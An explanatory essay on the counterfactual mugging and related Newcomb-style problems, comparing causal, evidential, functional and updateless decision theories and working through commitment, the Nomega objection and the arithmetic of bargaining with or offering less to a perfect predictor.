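# Bargaining and commitment in counterfactual mugging and related Newcomb-style problems

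## The counterfactual mugging and the question of negotiating

The counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory. A reliable predictor asks someone for money after a coin toss, explaining that if the coin had landed the other way, it would have given them a reward if it had predicted that they would pay when asked. Most discussion of the case concerns whether to pay, but one can also ask whether the person would do better by negotiating, for instance by offering a smaller sum. This question is harder than it looks because the reward was available only if the coin had landed the other way, and because the predictor can foresee everything the negotiator will say.

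### Nesov's problem

The story comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality. Omega, the predictor, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin, having decided to ask you for $100 if it came up tails, and that it did. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you are someone who would hand over the $100 on tails. Omega can predict whether you would pay even if it never asks. Your answer will affect nothing else in your life.

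Nesov rules out the easy answers. Omega is honest, so the coin really was fair and the $10,000 really was on offer. You will never meet Omega again, so paying earns no goodwill for a later round. Supposing that physics splits the world at every toss and that another copy of you got rich doesn't help either, because the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in practically all such worlds. Finally, you first hear of the game after the coin has landed, so you had no chance to commit yourself to paying. With notice, you could have made refusing cost more than paying by signing a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if you ever refused Omega.

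Counterfactual mugging is difficult because two simple calculations give opposite answers. A branch is one way the coin could have landed, together with what follows from it.

| | Heads branch | Tails branch | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who would pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Someone who would refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The coin has landed tails, so the agent loses $100 by paying and nothing by refusing. Averaged over both outcomes of the toss, however, being disposed to pay is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Both calculations are correct, and the puzzle is which one should guide the agent's choice.

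The conflict can arise even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. If Omega predicts correctly with probability q, then on heads payers receive the $10,000 with probability q and refusers receive it with probability 1 − q. Paying has the higher average payoff when 0.5 × $10,000 × (2q − 1) exceeds $50, which is true for any q above 50.5%.

### Newcomb's problem and four decision theories

Counterfactual mugging is related to Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take both or only the opaque one. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that she would leave the $1,000 behind. One-boxers therefore average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000, although at the moment of choice, taking the transparent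 box as well adds $1,000 whatever the opaque one contains. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) credits Gary Drescher with a transparent version, in which the agent can see into both boxes and the predictor fills the large one if and only if it predicts that she will take it alone upon seeing it full. To one-box, she must leave the $1,000 behind even though she can see that the million is already there. She still leaves with the million, whereas someone who pays Omega on tails loses $100 for a benefit she would have received only if the coin had landed heads.

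Four decision theories matter for what follows.

Under **causal decision theory**, an agent chooses the act with the best effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* specifies that the relevant dependence of outcomes on acts is causal "rather than merely evidential". Her act cannot change what is in the boxes, so she takes both in either version of Newcomb's problem. She likewise refuses to pay Omega, because handing over $100 cannot change how the coin landed.

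Under **evidential decision theory**, the agent chooses the act that would be the best news, given everything she has observed. She one-boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem because leaving the $1,000 behind would be excellent evidence that the other box contains a million. In the transparent version, she can already see the million, so her act is no longer evidence about it and she takes both boxes. In the counterfactual mugging, she likewise already knows that the coin landed tails, so paying would only be news that she is $100 poorer, and she refuses.

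Under **functional decision theory**, the agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would turn out best. Omega's model of her computes the same function, so the function's output for "tails, and Omega wants $100" determines both whether she pays on tails and whether Omega pays on heads. She pays, and she one-boxes in both versions of Newcomb's problem. The theory has a gap here, because she has to suppose that the function gives an output that may be mathematically impossible for it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) objects that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to compute probabilities under such a supposition, and they themselves list this as an open problem.

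In **updateless decision theory**, the agent chooses a policy, which is a complete rule for what to do in every situation she might face. She picks the policy that is best by her prior beliefs, without updating on anything she has observed, and then follows it. Wei Dai first described the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), five months after Nesov's post. His first worked example was the mugging, which he wrote as a short computer program that runs once for each side of the coin. One run subtracts $100 if the agent's algorithm, given the information that this side came up, returns "give $100". The other run adds $10,000 if Omega predicts that the algorithm would return "give $100" in the first case. The agent chooses to pay because that answer has the highest average payoff over both runs.

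The first two theories are updateful, meaning the agent picks the act that is best given everything observed so far. Functional decision theory combines updatelessness with an unusual notion of causation. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) separate the two and find that an updateless version of causal decision theory would also one-box in the transparent Newcomb problem, with no appeal to mathematical functions. Such an agent would also pay in the counterfactual mugging if Omega makes its prediction by examining her, because her policy is then an ordinary cause of the prediction and she does not update on how the coin landed.

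Updateful agents disagree with their earlier selves about whether to pay. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* considers the case where Omega predicts by scanning the agent and running a copy. Before the scan, a causal decision theorist would commit to paying because the copy would inherit the commitment, but after the scan she would refuse to commit, even if nobody had yet seen the coin. An evidential decision theorist would commit at any time until she learns how the coin fell. This assumes that the agent is sure she is not the copy. If she thinks she may be the copy, paying can cause the real agent to receive $10,000, and even a causal decision theorist may pay.

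### Acts and policies

The difference between choosing an act and choosing a policy is easy to overlook in the mugging, because "pay" and "refuse" describe both. Omega asks for money only on tails, so the only part of a policy that matters is what the agent would do there. The act of paying happens only on tails and costs $100, but the policy of paying is a fact about the agent in both branches, and Omega responds to it on heads, where she never gets to act. *Updateless decision theories*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, draws the distinction in terms of inputs. An updateless agent expects her payoff to depend on what she would do given any input, including inputs she never receives.

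MacDermott and colleagues stress that an agent will pay only if she evaluates whole policies and does so without conditioning on what she has seen. Even if she considers every possible policy, she will still refuse if she ranks them by their value given that the coin landed tails, because the policy of paying then scores −$100.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) give a general argument for selecting policies. An agent who selects policies can always pick one that imitates an agent who conditions on her observations, but the reverse is not always possible. The policy-selector therefore does at least as well whenever the two agents would choose differently. This is correct if doing well means having a higher average payoff under the prior. Someone who has seen tails and thinks that average no longer concerns her can accept the argument and still refuse to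 pay the $100.

Dai's first version of the theory still chose one output at a time, and a small example from LessWrong shows how this can lose money. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The agent gets nothing, however, if a simulation indicates that it would have answered differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent that chooses each answer separately has to guess what it would have said in the other case. If it thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that it would have said "$20", then "$10" has the higher expected value, so it says "$10" and gets at most $10. Dai's later version compares complete rules, which give an answer for each side of the coin. Of the four possible rules, "$20 either way" is worth $20, "$10 either way" is worth $10, and the two mixed rules are worth nothing. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*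 (McAllister, 2011) gives a formal statement in which the agent computes the expected utility of every mapping from inputs to outputs before it receives any input, keeps the best mapping f\*, and on receiving an input X returns f\*(X).

### When the agent may speak

Nesov's agent can only hand over $100 or keep it. She cannot offer $60 or ask Omega to prove something first. Such replies are compatible with Omega being a predictor, but the problem as stated doesn't allow them. Only an agent who would otherwise pay the full $100 has a reason to haggle, since an updateful agent intends to refuse and will lose nothing.

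Letting her speak enlarges the set of policies very quickly. Suppose she may name any whole number of dollars from 0 to 100, Omega answers yes or no, and she then either pays (her own figure after a yes, the full $100 after a no) or walks away. A plan now consists of an opening figure, an act to follow a yes and an act to follow a no, which makes 101 × 2 × 2 = 404 plans instead of two. Each further round multiplies the number again, and a conversation with no limit on its length allows infinitely many. The definition of a policy still applies if an observation includes everything the two parties have said so far and an action may be a sentence. It is less clear that she can choose a policy in advance. A negotiation can lead to a great many situations, and according to *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of unsolved problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, updateless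 decision theory only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations.

A card game from the same work shows how speaking in one branch can lose money in another. Alice draws a card that is either high or low and may reveal it. Bob, who predicts her habits perfectly but cannot see the card, then states his probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. With a low card, she would like to show it, since p would fall to zero and she would lose nothing. But if she habitually shows low cards, Bob can infer a high card from her silence, which costs her a full dollar, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob stays at one half and she loses 25 cents every time. *Embedded Agency* treats this game as equivalent to the counterfactual mugging, because the low-card Alice gives up 25 cents by keeping quiet so that the high-card Alice can save 75. A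 remark to Omega on tails may likewise lose the speaker money on heads, because Omega's payment there depends on what sort of person would make that remark.

Allowing negotiation also changes what Omega has to predict. In the original problem, it predicts one answer to one question. If the agent can negotiate, then when the coin lands heads, Omega has to predict how a conversation that never takes place would have gone, including what Omega itself would have said.

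It matters exactly what Omega predicts. MacDermott and colleagues discuss an agent in the transparent Newcomb problem who takes one box if and only if the million is missing. A predictor that fills the box exactly when it expects her to one-box will always be wrong about her. Their remedy is for the predictor to forecast her rule, such as what she would do if she saw a full box, instead of her act. A negotiator could cause the same trouble by waiting for Omega to announce its prediction and then doing the opposite, so Omega likewise has to predict what she would do after hearing particular words.

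If a player can bargain, Omega's promise no longer determines who gets the $10,000, even if Omega predicts her rule perfectly. She might offer $60 first and pay the full $100 if Omega refused. Whether she "would have paid $100" then depends on Omega's policy as well as her own. If Omega would have accepted the $60, she is someone who pays $60, and Nesov's story has no rule for that case.

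## What it means to be committed to paying

On heads, Omega pays only people who are committed to paying on tails. A commitment here is anything that fixes an agent's later behaviour so that others can rely on it or predict it. A signed contract or a stubborn character can do this, and Omega pays for either. The kind of commitment matters more to the agent, because in *Counterfactual Mugging* she first hears of the game after the toss, and most kinds have to be in place before then.

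### Four kinds of commitment

An enforceable contract, such as Nesov's with its $1,000 penalty, makes refusing more expensive than paying, so the signatory pays on tails whatever decision theory she follows. Any penalty above $100 would have the same effect. But she can't sign a contract about a game she has never heard of. She could sign one after the toss, but if she would rather keep her $100, she has no reason to penalize herself for keeping it. A contract covering every predictor she might meet would work if she had signed it beforehand.

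Self-modification changes the agent instead of the price. Derek Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) describes a robber who threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and when the robber sees this, he realises that threats are now useless. An agent who could rewrite how she makes decisions could do something similar for predictors, even before anyone had described a particular game to her.

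Which Omegas she would make herself pay depends on the decision theory she holds when she modifies herself. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor made its prediction before the agent was born. A causal decision theorist who can bind herself will still take both boxes, because nothing she does in her lifetime can affect what is in them. By the same reasoning, she would make herself pay only those Omegas whose predictions come after the modification. Once she knows that the coin landed tails, she has no reason to modify herself, since she would only lose $100.

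A resolution is easier to make and easier to drop. According to *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor* (Ferrero 2010), a decision about the future binds us but leaves us in rational control when the time comes to act, rather than triggering a mechanism that takes over. This is a problem for anyone who hopes a resolution will make her do something she will then see no reason to do.

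The standard example is the toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire pays you tonight for sincerely intending to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, whether or not you drink it. *Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009) considers solving it with a promise to oneself and points out that whoever receives a promise can usually release the person who made it. It then suggests looking for a forward-looking reason to keep the promise. Perhaps people who break their resolutions lose the ability to make useful ones. Nesov's agent can't appeal to this, because her answer to Omega affects nothing else in her life. She can resolve to pay after hearing about tails, but resolving to hand over $100 in a few seconds hardly differs from deciding to do it. Omega also predicts whether she would pay, so a resolution she would abandon when asked for the money earns her nothing on heads.

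Finally, an agent who chooses by policy needs no separate act of commitment. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) writes the function that fixes an agent's decision as f(x), where x describes the agent's situation. Beforehand, the agent might ask what will happen if she chooses c in situation x, and afterwards what would have happened if she had chosen c. Topper argues that these are the same question, namely what follows if f(x) = c. If she answers it the same way whenever it comes up, she doesn't need a contract to hold her to her answer and gives up nothing to commit herself, even if she heard of the game late.

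This explains why she would not waver, but not why she should decide to pay. Topper's formula for expected utility weighs outcomes by their probability given x. If x includes the news that the coin landed tails, refusing has the higher expected utility. She will pay only if she also takes the updateless step of leaving that news out of the probabilities, and that step needs its own justification.

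Meacham distinguishes two meanings of binding oneself. The first is having extra options, so that at every point in a decision tree, the agent can choose an act that leads straight to the outcome she would have reached by following some complete plan. Contracts and self-modification are rough real-world versions of this. The second is having extra willpower, so that she always carries out the plans she makes. Meacham argues that willpower does nothing for people who follow standard decision theory, because they would carry out any plan that accords with the theory anyway, and carrying out a plan that violates it would mean they no longer follow the theory.

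### The argument from binding

People who think the agent should pay often argue from what she would have done with notice. In steps, the argument is:

1. By the prior, paying is the best policy.
2. If she had been able to bind herself before the toss, she would therefore have bound herself to pay.
3. She should now do what she would have bound herself to do.

The first premise rests on payers averaging $4,950 and refusers nothing. One objection is that the agent never held the beliefs behind this average. Before Omega turned up, she knew nothing about the game, and by the time she knew the rules she also knew that the coin had landed tails. To calculate the average, she has to set aside the result of the toss and keep the rest of what she now knows. A defender can answer that this is harmless because the coin was fair, so the odds without the result are one half. That is true of the coin,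 but it doesn't explain why she should set aside the result and keep the news that Omega exists, and the case for paying can depend on whether she keeps it.

The second premise is true only of some agents, because a causal decision theorist who could no longer affect the prediction would not have bound herself. We can avoid this problem by choosing a version of the story in which Omega examines her after she has had the chance to bind herself. An updateless agent doesn't need the premise, since she pays simply because paying is the best policy. The premise is meant to persuade people who don't already choose by policy.

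Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. The agent never actually committed to paying, and it isn't obvious why she should hand over $100 as if she had. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who takes one box as if she had committed to it gets excellent evidence that she was disposed to do so and that the million is there. In the mugging, an agent who refuses to pay on tails, as if she had never committed, learns that she never had and keeps her $100.

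Meacham's paper bears on this premise, though it uses other cases, including one from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one over two minutes. The whole apple is worth one unit of utility to her, but she loses ten units if she accepts infinitely many pieces. Accepting each piece makes her slightly better off whatever she does about the others, so she accepts them all and ends up at −9. If she had been able to bind herself, she could have taken the first hundred pieces and stopped.

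Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that standard decision theory is not at fault, because the disaster happens only to agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham calls this the Binding Principle. Someone who defends refusing to pay the mugger could use it to argue that if the agent regrets anything, it should be her lack of notice. Meacham rejects the principle because adding binding options changes the problem, and a theory that does badly in the original problem isn't excused by doing well in the changed one. He gives the example of a man who must flee to one of two cities and knows that Death is waiting in whichever one Death predicted he would choose. With a coin that Death can't predict, the man would have a 50% chance of surviving, but that doesn't make a theory's advice any better for a man without one.

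Nor can standard decision theory plead that every theory fails such agents. Meacham constructs one that doesn't, which he calls cohesive decision theory. A comprehensive strategy CS assigns an act to every decision problem an agent could face, and its score is

CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) · iu(wᵢ)

where ic(wᵢ : CS) is the agent's initial credence in world wᵢ on the supposition that she follows the strategy, and iu(wᵢ) is the initial utility she assigns to that world. She then does whatever the highest-scoring strategy tells her to do in her present situation. If her initial credences include Omega's game and give each side of the coin one half, strategies that pay on tails score $4,950 more than otherwise identical strategies that refuse, and so she pays. She doesn't need any willpower or earlier plan. The theory is very close to the updateless decision theory that Dai had described the year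 before, without the talk of algorithms.

A natural objection is that the reasonable thing for her to do is act on her current beliefs instead of her initial ones. Meacham replies that this begs the question. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current credences, the objection assumes the standard theory, and if it means following cohesive decision theory, she is already being reasonable. He also points out that her strategy takes account of what she has learned, since it can prescribe different acts on heads and tails.

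This reply shows that the complaint fails as a refutation, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to pay. Meacham thinks the theory is supported to the extent that its verdicts are intuitively right, and people disagree about whether its verdict in the mugging is right. Another awkward verdict is that an alcoholic who expects to start drinking if she goes to a bar should go anyway, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. Meacham also counts it as counterintuitive that, on the theory's evidential version, one should take only one box when both are transparent, which is the case most like the mugging. He allows that some form of standard decision theory may still be the best theory overall.

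Eve also differs from the person who refuses Omega. Eve can foresee that she will lose nine units and does lose them, whereas the refuser keeps her $100 on tails and has lost nothing, given everything she knows. Rejecting the Binding Principle removes one excuse for refusing, but whether the refuser needs an excuse depends on whether the heads branch still matters to her decision.

### Gauthier and Parfit on useful dispositions

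David Gauthier defended something like the third premise in *Morals by Agreement*, without involving predictors. McClennen (2009), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, summarises him as holding that, under certain conditions, it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme even when another act would serve one better. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, calls a person with this disposition a constrained maximiser and sets out the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the disposition because it brings the highest utility one can practically get when dealing with similar people. Second, once one has the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

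The first step depends on other people being able to tell who would cheat. Gauthier held that we are "translucent" enough for them to do this much of the time, and Omega can do it by stipulation. The second step is harder. Suppose my aim is for my life to go well. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, holds that an act is then rational if it comes from a disposition that serves this aim, even if the act itself doesn't. He grants that it is natural to think I should simply ask how each possible act would affect my life.

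Parfit replies that it can be rational to give oneself a disposition and irrational to act on it. He imagines being on a desert island with someone who tries to enslave him by regularly threatening to set off a bomb. Each can see how the other is disposed, so Parfit's only way to stay free is to become a person who ignores threats. He does so, reasonably expecting to be better off. Then the other person, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut. Parfit thinks it would be irrational to ignore this threat and let himself be killed.

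Gauthier at first accepted that ignoring the threat would be rational, but later revised his view. Parfit sets out three versions of Gauthier's view, which differ on what someone should do when the coin lands tails and Omega asks for $100.

- (A) It is rational to act on a disposition if one acquired it because one reasonably believed it would make one's life go better. Someone who became a payer with such games in mind should therefore pay. This is the version that requires Parfit to die over a coconut.
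- (B) One must also still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition did make one's life go better. If this is the only such game she has ever been in, the payer now knows that her disposition has brought her nothing and will cost $100 if she acts on it, so she need not pay. If it won her $10,000 from some other predictor last year, (B) tells her to pay, which is a strange thing for the decision to depend on.
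- (C) One must have reason to believe that having the disposition is making one's life go better at the time of acting. On tails it isn't, so (C) gives her no reason to pay, whatever she won last year.

The revisions that let Gauthier avoid the coconut objection therefore remove most of the support for paying Omega. One could restore it by counting the payer's 50% chance of $10,000 as a real benefit, even though the coin went against her. But becoming a threat-ignorer was also a good bet when Parfit made it, so by that rule he should let the bomb go off. An updateless agent accepts this if ignoring threats was the best policy by her prior. Gauthier's examples are also easier cases than the mugging, because trustworthy people receive the benefits of cooperation in the same life in which they make the sacrifices, whereas someone who pays Omega on tails gets nothing.

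Parfit also reports an objection by Shelly Kagan to Gauthier, who had argued that his own theory is true because the self-interest theory implies that we should stop believing it and believe his instead. Kagan answered that if the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's incompatible theory is false, and if the self-interest theory is false, it doesn't matter what it implies we should believe. The same objection applies to the popular argument that updateless decision theory must be right because a causal decision theorist would choose to become updateless before meeting a predictor.

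A defender of paying can drop the appeal to causal decision theory and argue instead that we are thinking about muggings in advance, when the best policy is the one with the highest average payoff. The refuser answers that this average includes the heads branch, and that they disagree about whether that branch should count after tails. Each side is consistent by its own standard. The symmetric mugging, in which refusers end up poorer however the coin lands, is an attempt to break the deadlock.

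### Nomega and the choice of prior

So far, "the prior" has meant the beliefs of someone who knows Omega's rules but not how the coin landed. Cohesive decision theory doesn't obviously start from those beliefs. Meacham considers three readings of "initial credence": the first credence the agent ever had, which he finds arbitrary; the credence she ought to have with no evidence; and the initial credence of an ideal subject in her situation. On the first reading, an agent who came into existence after the toss, already certain of tails, would refuse to pay, while one who came into existence uncertain might pay. On the second, she has no evidence that Omega exists, so she must also give some weight to beings who reward people for refusing.

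A comment under *Counterfactual Mugging* introduced such a being, now usually spelled Nomega. Nomega is as honest and reliable as Omega. It predicts what you would do if you met Omega and Omega asked for $100. If you would refuse, it gives you $10,000, and if you would pay, it gives you nothing. It asks you for nothing itself. A version of the argument from 2020 gives Omega and Nomega equal probability:

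| Scenario | Probability | Committed to paying | Not committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega, coin lands heads | 0.25 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Omega, coin lands tails | 0.25 | −$100 | $0 |
| Nomega | 0.5 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Average | | $2,475 | $5,000 |

By this prior, an updateless agent should refuse. More generally, let p be the probability of Nomega and 1 − p that of Omega. Committing is worth 4,950(1 − p) dollars and not committing is worth 10,000p, so committing is better only if p is below 4,950/14,950 = 99/299, or about 0.33. (One calculation under Nesov's post gives 9/29, about 0.31, because it uses $1,000 instead of $100.) Omega must be slightly more than twice as likely as Nomega, because Omega pays only when the coin lands heads, whereas Nomega pays refusers every time.

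If the agent may ignore Nomega because she has met Omega instead, she may also ignore heads because she has seen the coin land tails, and then she shouldn't pay.

A subtler version of this reply is that updateless agents can respond to evidence without changing their prior. Suppose there is a 75% chance a sign will tell you to press a red button for $5 and a 25% chance it will tell you to press a green one. If the sign says green, an updateless agent presses green, because her response to that sign makes no difference in the cases where it says red. But this doesn't solve the problem Nomega poses, because Nomega's payment depends on what she would do if she met Omega.

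A better reply is that a reasonable prior would make Nomega less probable than Omega, because Nomega takes longer to describe. The description has to include Omega's game and then add that someone else rewards people for refusing to play it. If a prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit needed to describe it, two extra bits would bring p down to 0.2, and a hundred would make Nomega negligible. This holds even if Nomega can predict her without simulating her, since the description still has to specify which game the prediction is about. This is a good answer for anyone with such a prior, but someone with a different prior can accept the arithmetic and still refuse to pay.

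Another reply is that the objection proves too much. If Nomega is allowed, so is a third being that gives $10,000 to everyone who would pay Omega. If this being is as likely as Nomega, the two cancel out, leaving only Omega's game to consider. A being that offered $50,000 would make paying the better choice, and inventing other beings would make cooperation or defection correct in any prisoner's dilemma. The cancellation assumes that these beings are equally likely, and if their rewards can be arbitrarily large, a tiny difference in probability could determine whether the agent should pay, as in Pascal's wager.

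Most discussions avoid all this by keeping Omega's rules fixed and having the agent forget only the coin toss. Other thought experiments rely on similar conventions, such as the assumption in Newcomb's problem that the banknotes are genuine, but this one has more effect on the answer. Updateless decision theory doesn't require an agent to forget the coin while remembering Omega. Doing so makes the problem manageable, and it is probably what Nesov intended. The claim that updateless agents pay is therefore about agents whose prior already favours Omega, and an agent who knew that Nomegas were common would be right to refuse.

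She may also be unsure what her prior was. For this case, Meacham has a second version of his theory, which averages the initial credences she now thinks she might have had and uses her current utilities. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she originally gave Nomega a probability of 0.1 or 0.5, and Omega the rest. The average for Nomega is 0.3, so committing is worth $3,465 and not committing is worth $3,000, and she pays. If the two possibilities had been 0.1 and 0.6, the average would have been 0.35 and she would have refused.

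Haggling would give someone who refuses because of Nomega little more reason to commit. If Omega asks for c dollars and Nomega withholds its reward from anyone who would pay Omega anything, committing is the better choice when p is below (10,000 − c)/(30,000 − c). Lowering the price from $100 to zero raises that limit only from 0.331 to 0.333.

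## Offering less than the predictor asks

Someone willing to pay Omega may still try to pay less. Suppose that on tails, when Omega asks for $100, she replies: "I will pay $60 if you commit that you would have paid me $10,000 on heads." If this works, she saves $40 on tails, or $20 on average over both outcomes. If it instead means that she pays nothing on tails and gets no prize on heads, she loses $4,950 on average.

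No one seems to have published a full analysis of such offers, though a few comments under *Counterfactual Mugging* briefly discuss them. The break-even figures and bargaining prices below are original calculations that apply standard methods to Nesov's numbers.

### A promise about heads

In an ordinary sale, the buyer pays and the seller then hands over the goods. Omega can't do this once the coin has landed tails, because it had something to hand over only on heads. One commenter gives an everyday version of the problem. A company sells $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize until only two remain, one of which must win. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, picks the wrong one and asks for his $100 back. The commenter only asks whether you should pay. Suppose instead you offered Bob $60 on the condition that he would have given you the $10,000 if your ticket had won. Bob could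 tell you whether he would have, but it would be too late for him to do anything to make it true.

Omega is in Bob's position, since it has no later behaviour on heads that a commitment could determine. When it says "I commit that I would have paid you", it is describing a rule it already had. Because Omega is honest, it can say this only if it did have that rule.

The offer therefore helps only if Omega's rule took such offers into account. A strict Omega pays on heads only if she would hand over the full $100 on tails. If she offers $60, it must tell her that it would have paid her nothing, and further bargaining can't change that. A more flexible Omega might predict the conversation on tails and pay on heads if they would have settled on $60 or more. (How it could predict a conversation in which it takes part is a separate problem.) This Omega can truthfully say that it would have paid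 her. But it would have done so because it foresaw that she would offer $60 and that it would accept, whether or not she also asked for a promise.

Omega's position on heads is much like hers on tails. When it has to hand over the $10,000, the coin has already landed heads and it will never collect anything from her. An updateful Omega that cared only about money would keep the $10,000, so it could not honestly agree to any price. On tails, the same Omega would want to agree to $1, because a promise about heads no longer costs it anything, and only its honesty would stop it. If Omega sincerely agrees to $60, then on heads it would have given up $10,000 for the sake of $60 that it could only have collected on tails. Why it would do that depends on what Omega wants.

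Much depends on whether Omega is honest. One commenter calculates that paying is worthwhile if there is at least a 1% chance that the stranger is a truthful and accurate predictor, because the prize is worth $5,000 on average and the payment costs $50. But the commenter adds that a man in a robe and mask pretending to be Omega could just as easily promise $1,000,000. He could also accept a much lower payment, since he never intended to pay anyone on heads and would be happy to leave with $5. If a bargainer weren't sure whom she was dealing with, a quick yes to a very low offer should make her more suspicious.

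Some commenters prefer a version in which the game is repeated daily, because the next toss then gives her a reason to keep paying. Repetition would also turn her counteroffer into an ordinary contract, since heads would eventually come up and she could see whether Omega kept to the terms. Nesov excludes repetition by having Omega leave for good.

In the only explicit counteroffer in the comments, a commenter would offer Omega $50 on tails in exchange for $5,000 immediately, plus a promise that on heads Omega would likewise have collected $50 and paid out $5,000.

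| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov's terms | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| The commenter's terms | +$4,950 | +$4,950 | +$4,950 |

The $50 offer leaves the average payoff unchanged, so the commenter is asking Omega to spread the prize over both branches rather than give a discount. This makes the deal much easier to accept, since even a causal decision theorist would give up $50 for $5,000 on tails. The commenter thinks the change would cost Omega essentially nothing. That is right on average, but on tails Omega would lose $4,950 instead of gaining $100.

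Spreading the prize does help people who dislike risk. Under Nesov's terms, someone who has $1,000 in savings and values every doubling of her wealth equally would end up with either $11,000 or $900. To her, this is as good as having √(11,000 × 900) ≈ $3,146 for certain, a gain of $2,146. If Omega instead gave her $3,000 whichever way the coin fell, she would be better off and Omega would save $1,950 on average. This bargain works only if Omega is willing to pay people on tails, which is when it asks them for money in counterfactual mugging.

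### When a lower offer is worth the risk

In Nesov's story, Omega would have paid on heads "only if you'd agree to give it $100". Taken literally, this excludes someone who would give at most $60. On average, she gains nothing if Omega refuses the $60 and loses $30 if it takes the money anyway, while someone who would pay the full $100 gains $4,950.

Suppose she isn't so sure of the rule. Perhaps Omega named $100 as an opening price, in the way that a market trader might. Let q be the probability that Omega counts an offer of x dollars as payment, and suppose that a refusal is final, so that no money changes hands in either branch. Offering x is then worth

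q × ½ × (10,000 − x)

on average, while paying in full is worth ½ × 9,900. The offer is at least as good when

q ≥ 9,900 / (10,000 − x).

The toss itself has no bearing on q, because Omega's rule is the same however the coin lands. Some values:

| Offer | Average saving if Omega counts it | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $49.50 | 99.0% |
| $50 | $25.00 | 99.5% |
| $90 | $5.00 | 99.9% |
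| $99 | $0.50 | 99.99% |

Whatever she offers, she needs to be almost certain that Omega will count it, because she can save at most $50 on average and a failed offer costs her $4,950. She needs to be even more certain for a small discount than for a large one, since she risks the same amount to save less. If Omega keeps her money even when it doesn't count the offer, the probability needed is (9,900 + x)/10,000, which is practically the same.

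A larger offer is presumably more likely to succeed, so q should depend on x. As a simple case, suppose Omega has a secret minimum that is equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100, and it counts any offer that reaches the minimum. An offer of x then succeeds with probability x/100 and is worth

(x/100) × ½ × (10,000 − x).

Offering $50 is worth $2,487.50, offering $99 is worth about $4,901, and paying the full $100 is worth $4,950. Each extra dollar she offers costs her at most 50 cents on average and adds one percentage point to her chance of a deal worth about $5,000. So she should pay in full, even though she knows Omega would probably have accepted less.

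This is mostly because the prize is so large. If Omega had offered only $120 on heads, paying in full would be worth $10 on average, and offering $60 would be worth 0.6 × ½ × (120 − 60) = $18. With the same uniform minimum and a prize of R dollars, the best offer is R/2, up to a maximum of $100. Offering less than the asking price is therefore better only if the prize is less than twice that price, and in Nesov's version the prize is a hundred times the price.

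A player can also offer less without saying so. *Cheating Omega*, a LessWrong post about players who use quantum randomness that a predictor can't foresee, asks how anyone would negotiate with such an agent. In the mugging, she could let a quantum device decide, with a 51% chance that she pays. Omega can predict the 51% but not the outcome. If it rewards everyone who is more likely than not to pay, she gets the $10,000 on heads and pays an average of $51 on tails. Her expected gain is $4,974.50, slightly more than if she were certain to pay.

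Omega can easily prevent this. Commenters under *Counterfactual Mugging* point out that in the original Newcomb's problem, the predictor leaves the box empty if it expects the player to toss a coin. They also mention a gentler rule, in which the chance of a full box equals the player's chance of taking one box. If Omega used that rule here, someone who pays with probability 51% would have a 51% chance of the prize, and the trick would be worth only 0.51 × $4,950 = $2,524.50.

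Omega could treat openly reduced offers the same way, paying $100 on heads for every dollar she would hand over on tails. An offer of $50 would then earn her $5,000 on heads and cost her $50 on tails, for an average gain of $2,475. Every dollar she held back would lower that average by $49.50.

### Offering less and then paying in full

The calculations so far assume that a refusal is final. She could instead offer $50 and pay the full $100 if Omega refuses. The commenter who proposed $50 for $5,000 had a similar plan, which was to pay the $100 if Omega said no and then try to rob Omega of it. Someone replied that being able to mug Omega makes the problem totally different.

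Without the robbery, this plan seems to cost her nothing, since she either gets the discount or pays what she would have paid anyway. It often works in a street market, because the seller can't tell whether a customer who walks away will come back. But Omega can predict what she will do, so if it prefers $100 to $50 and she would pay $100 after a refusal, it will refuse.

According to Topper, an agent who follows functional decision theory and faces an accurate predictor treats her own decision process as no less visible than a public commitment. The better the predictor, the more this helps an agent who means to keep her word, but if she is bluffing about leaving, Omega can see just as clearly that she would pay in full.

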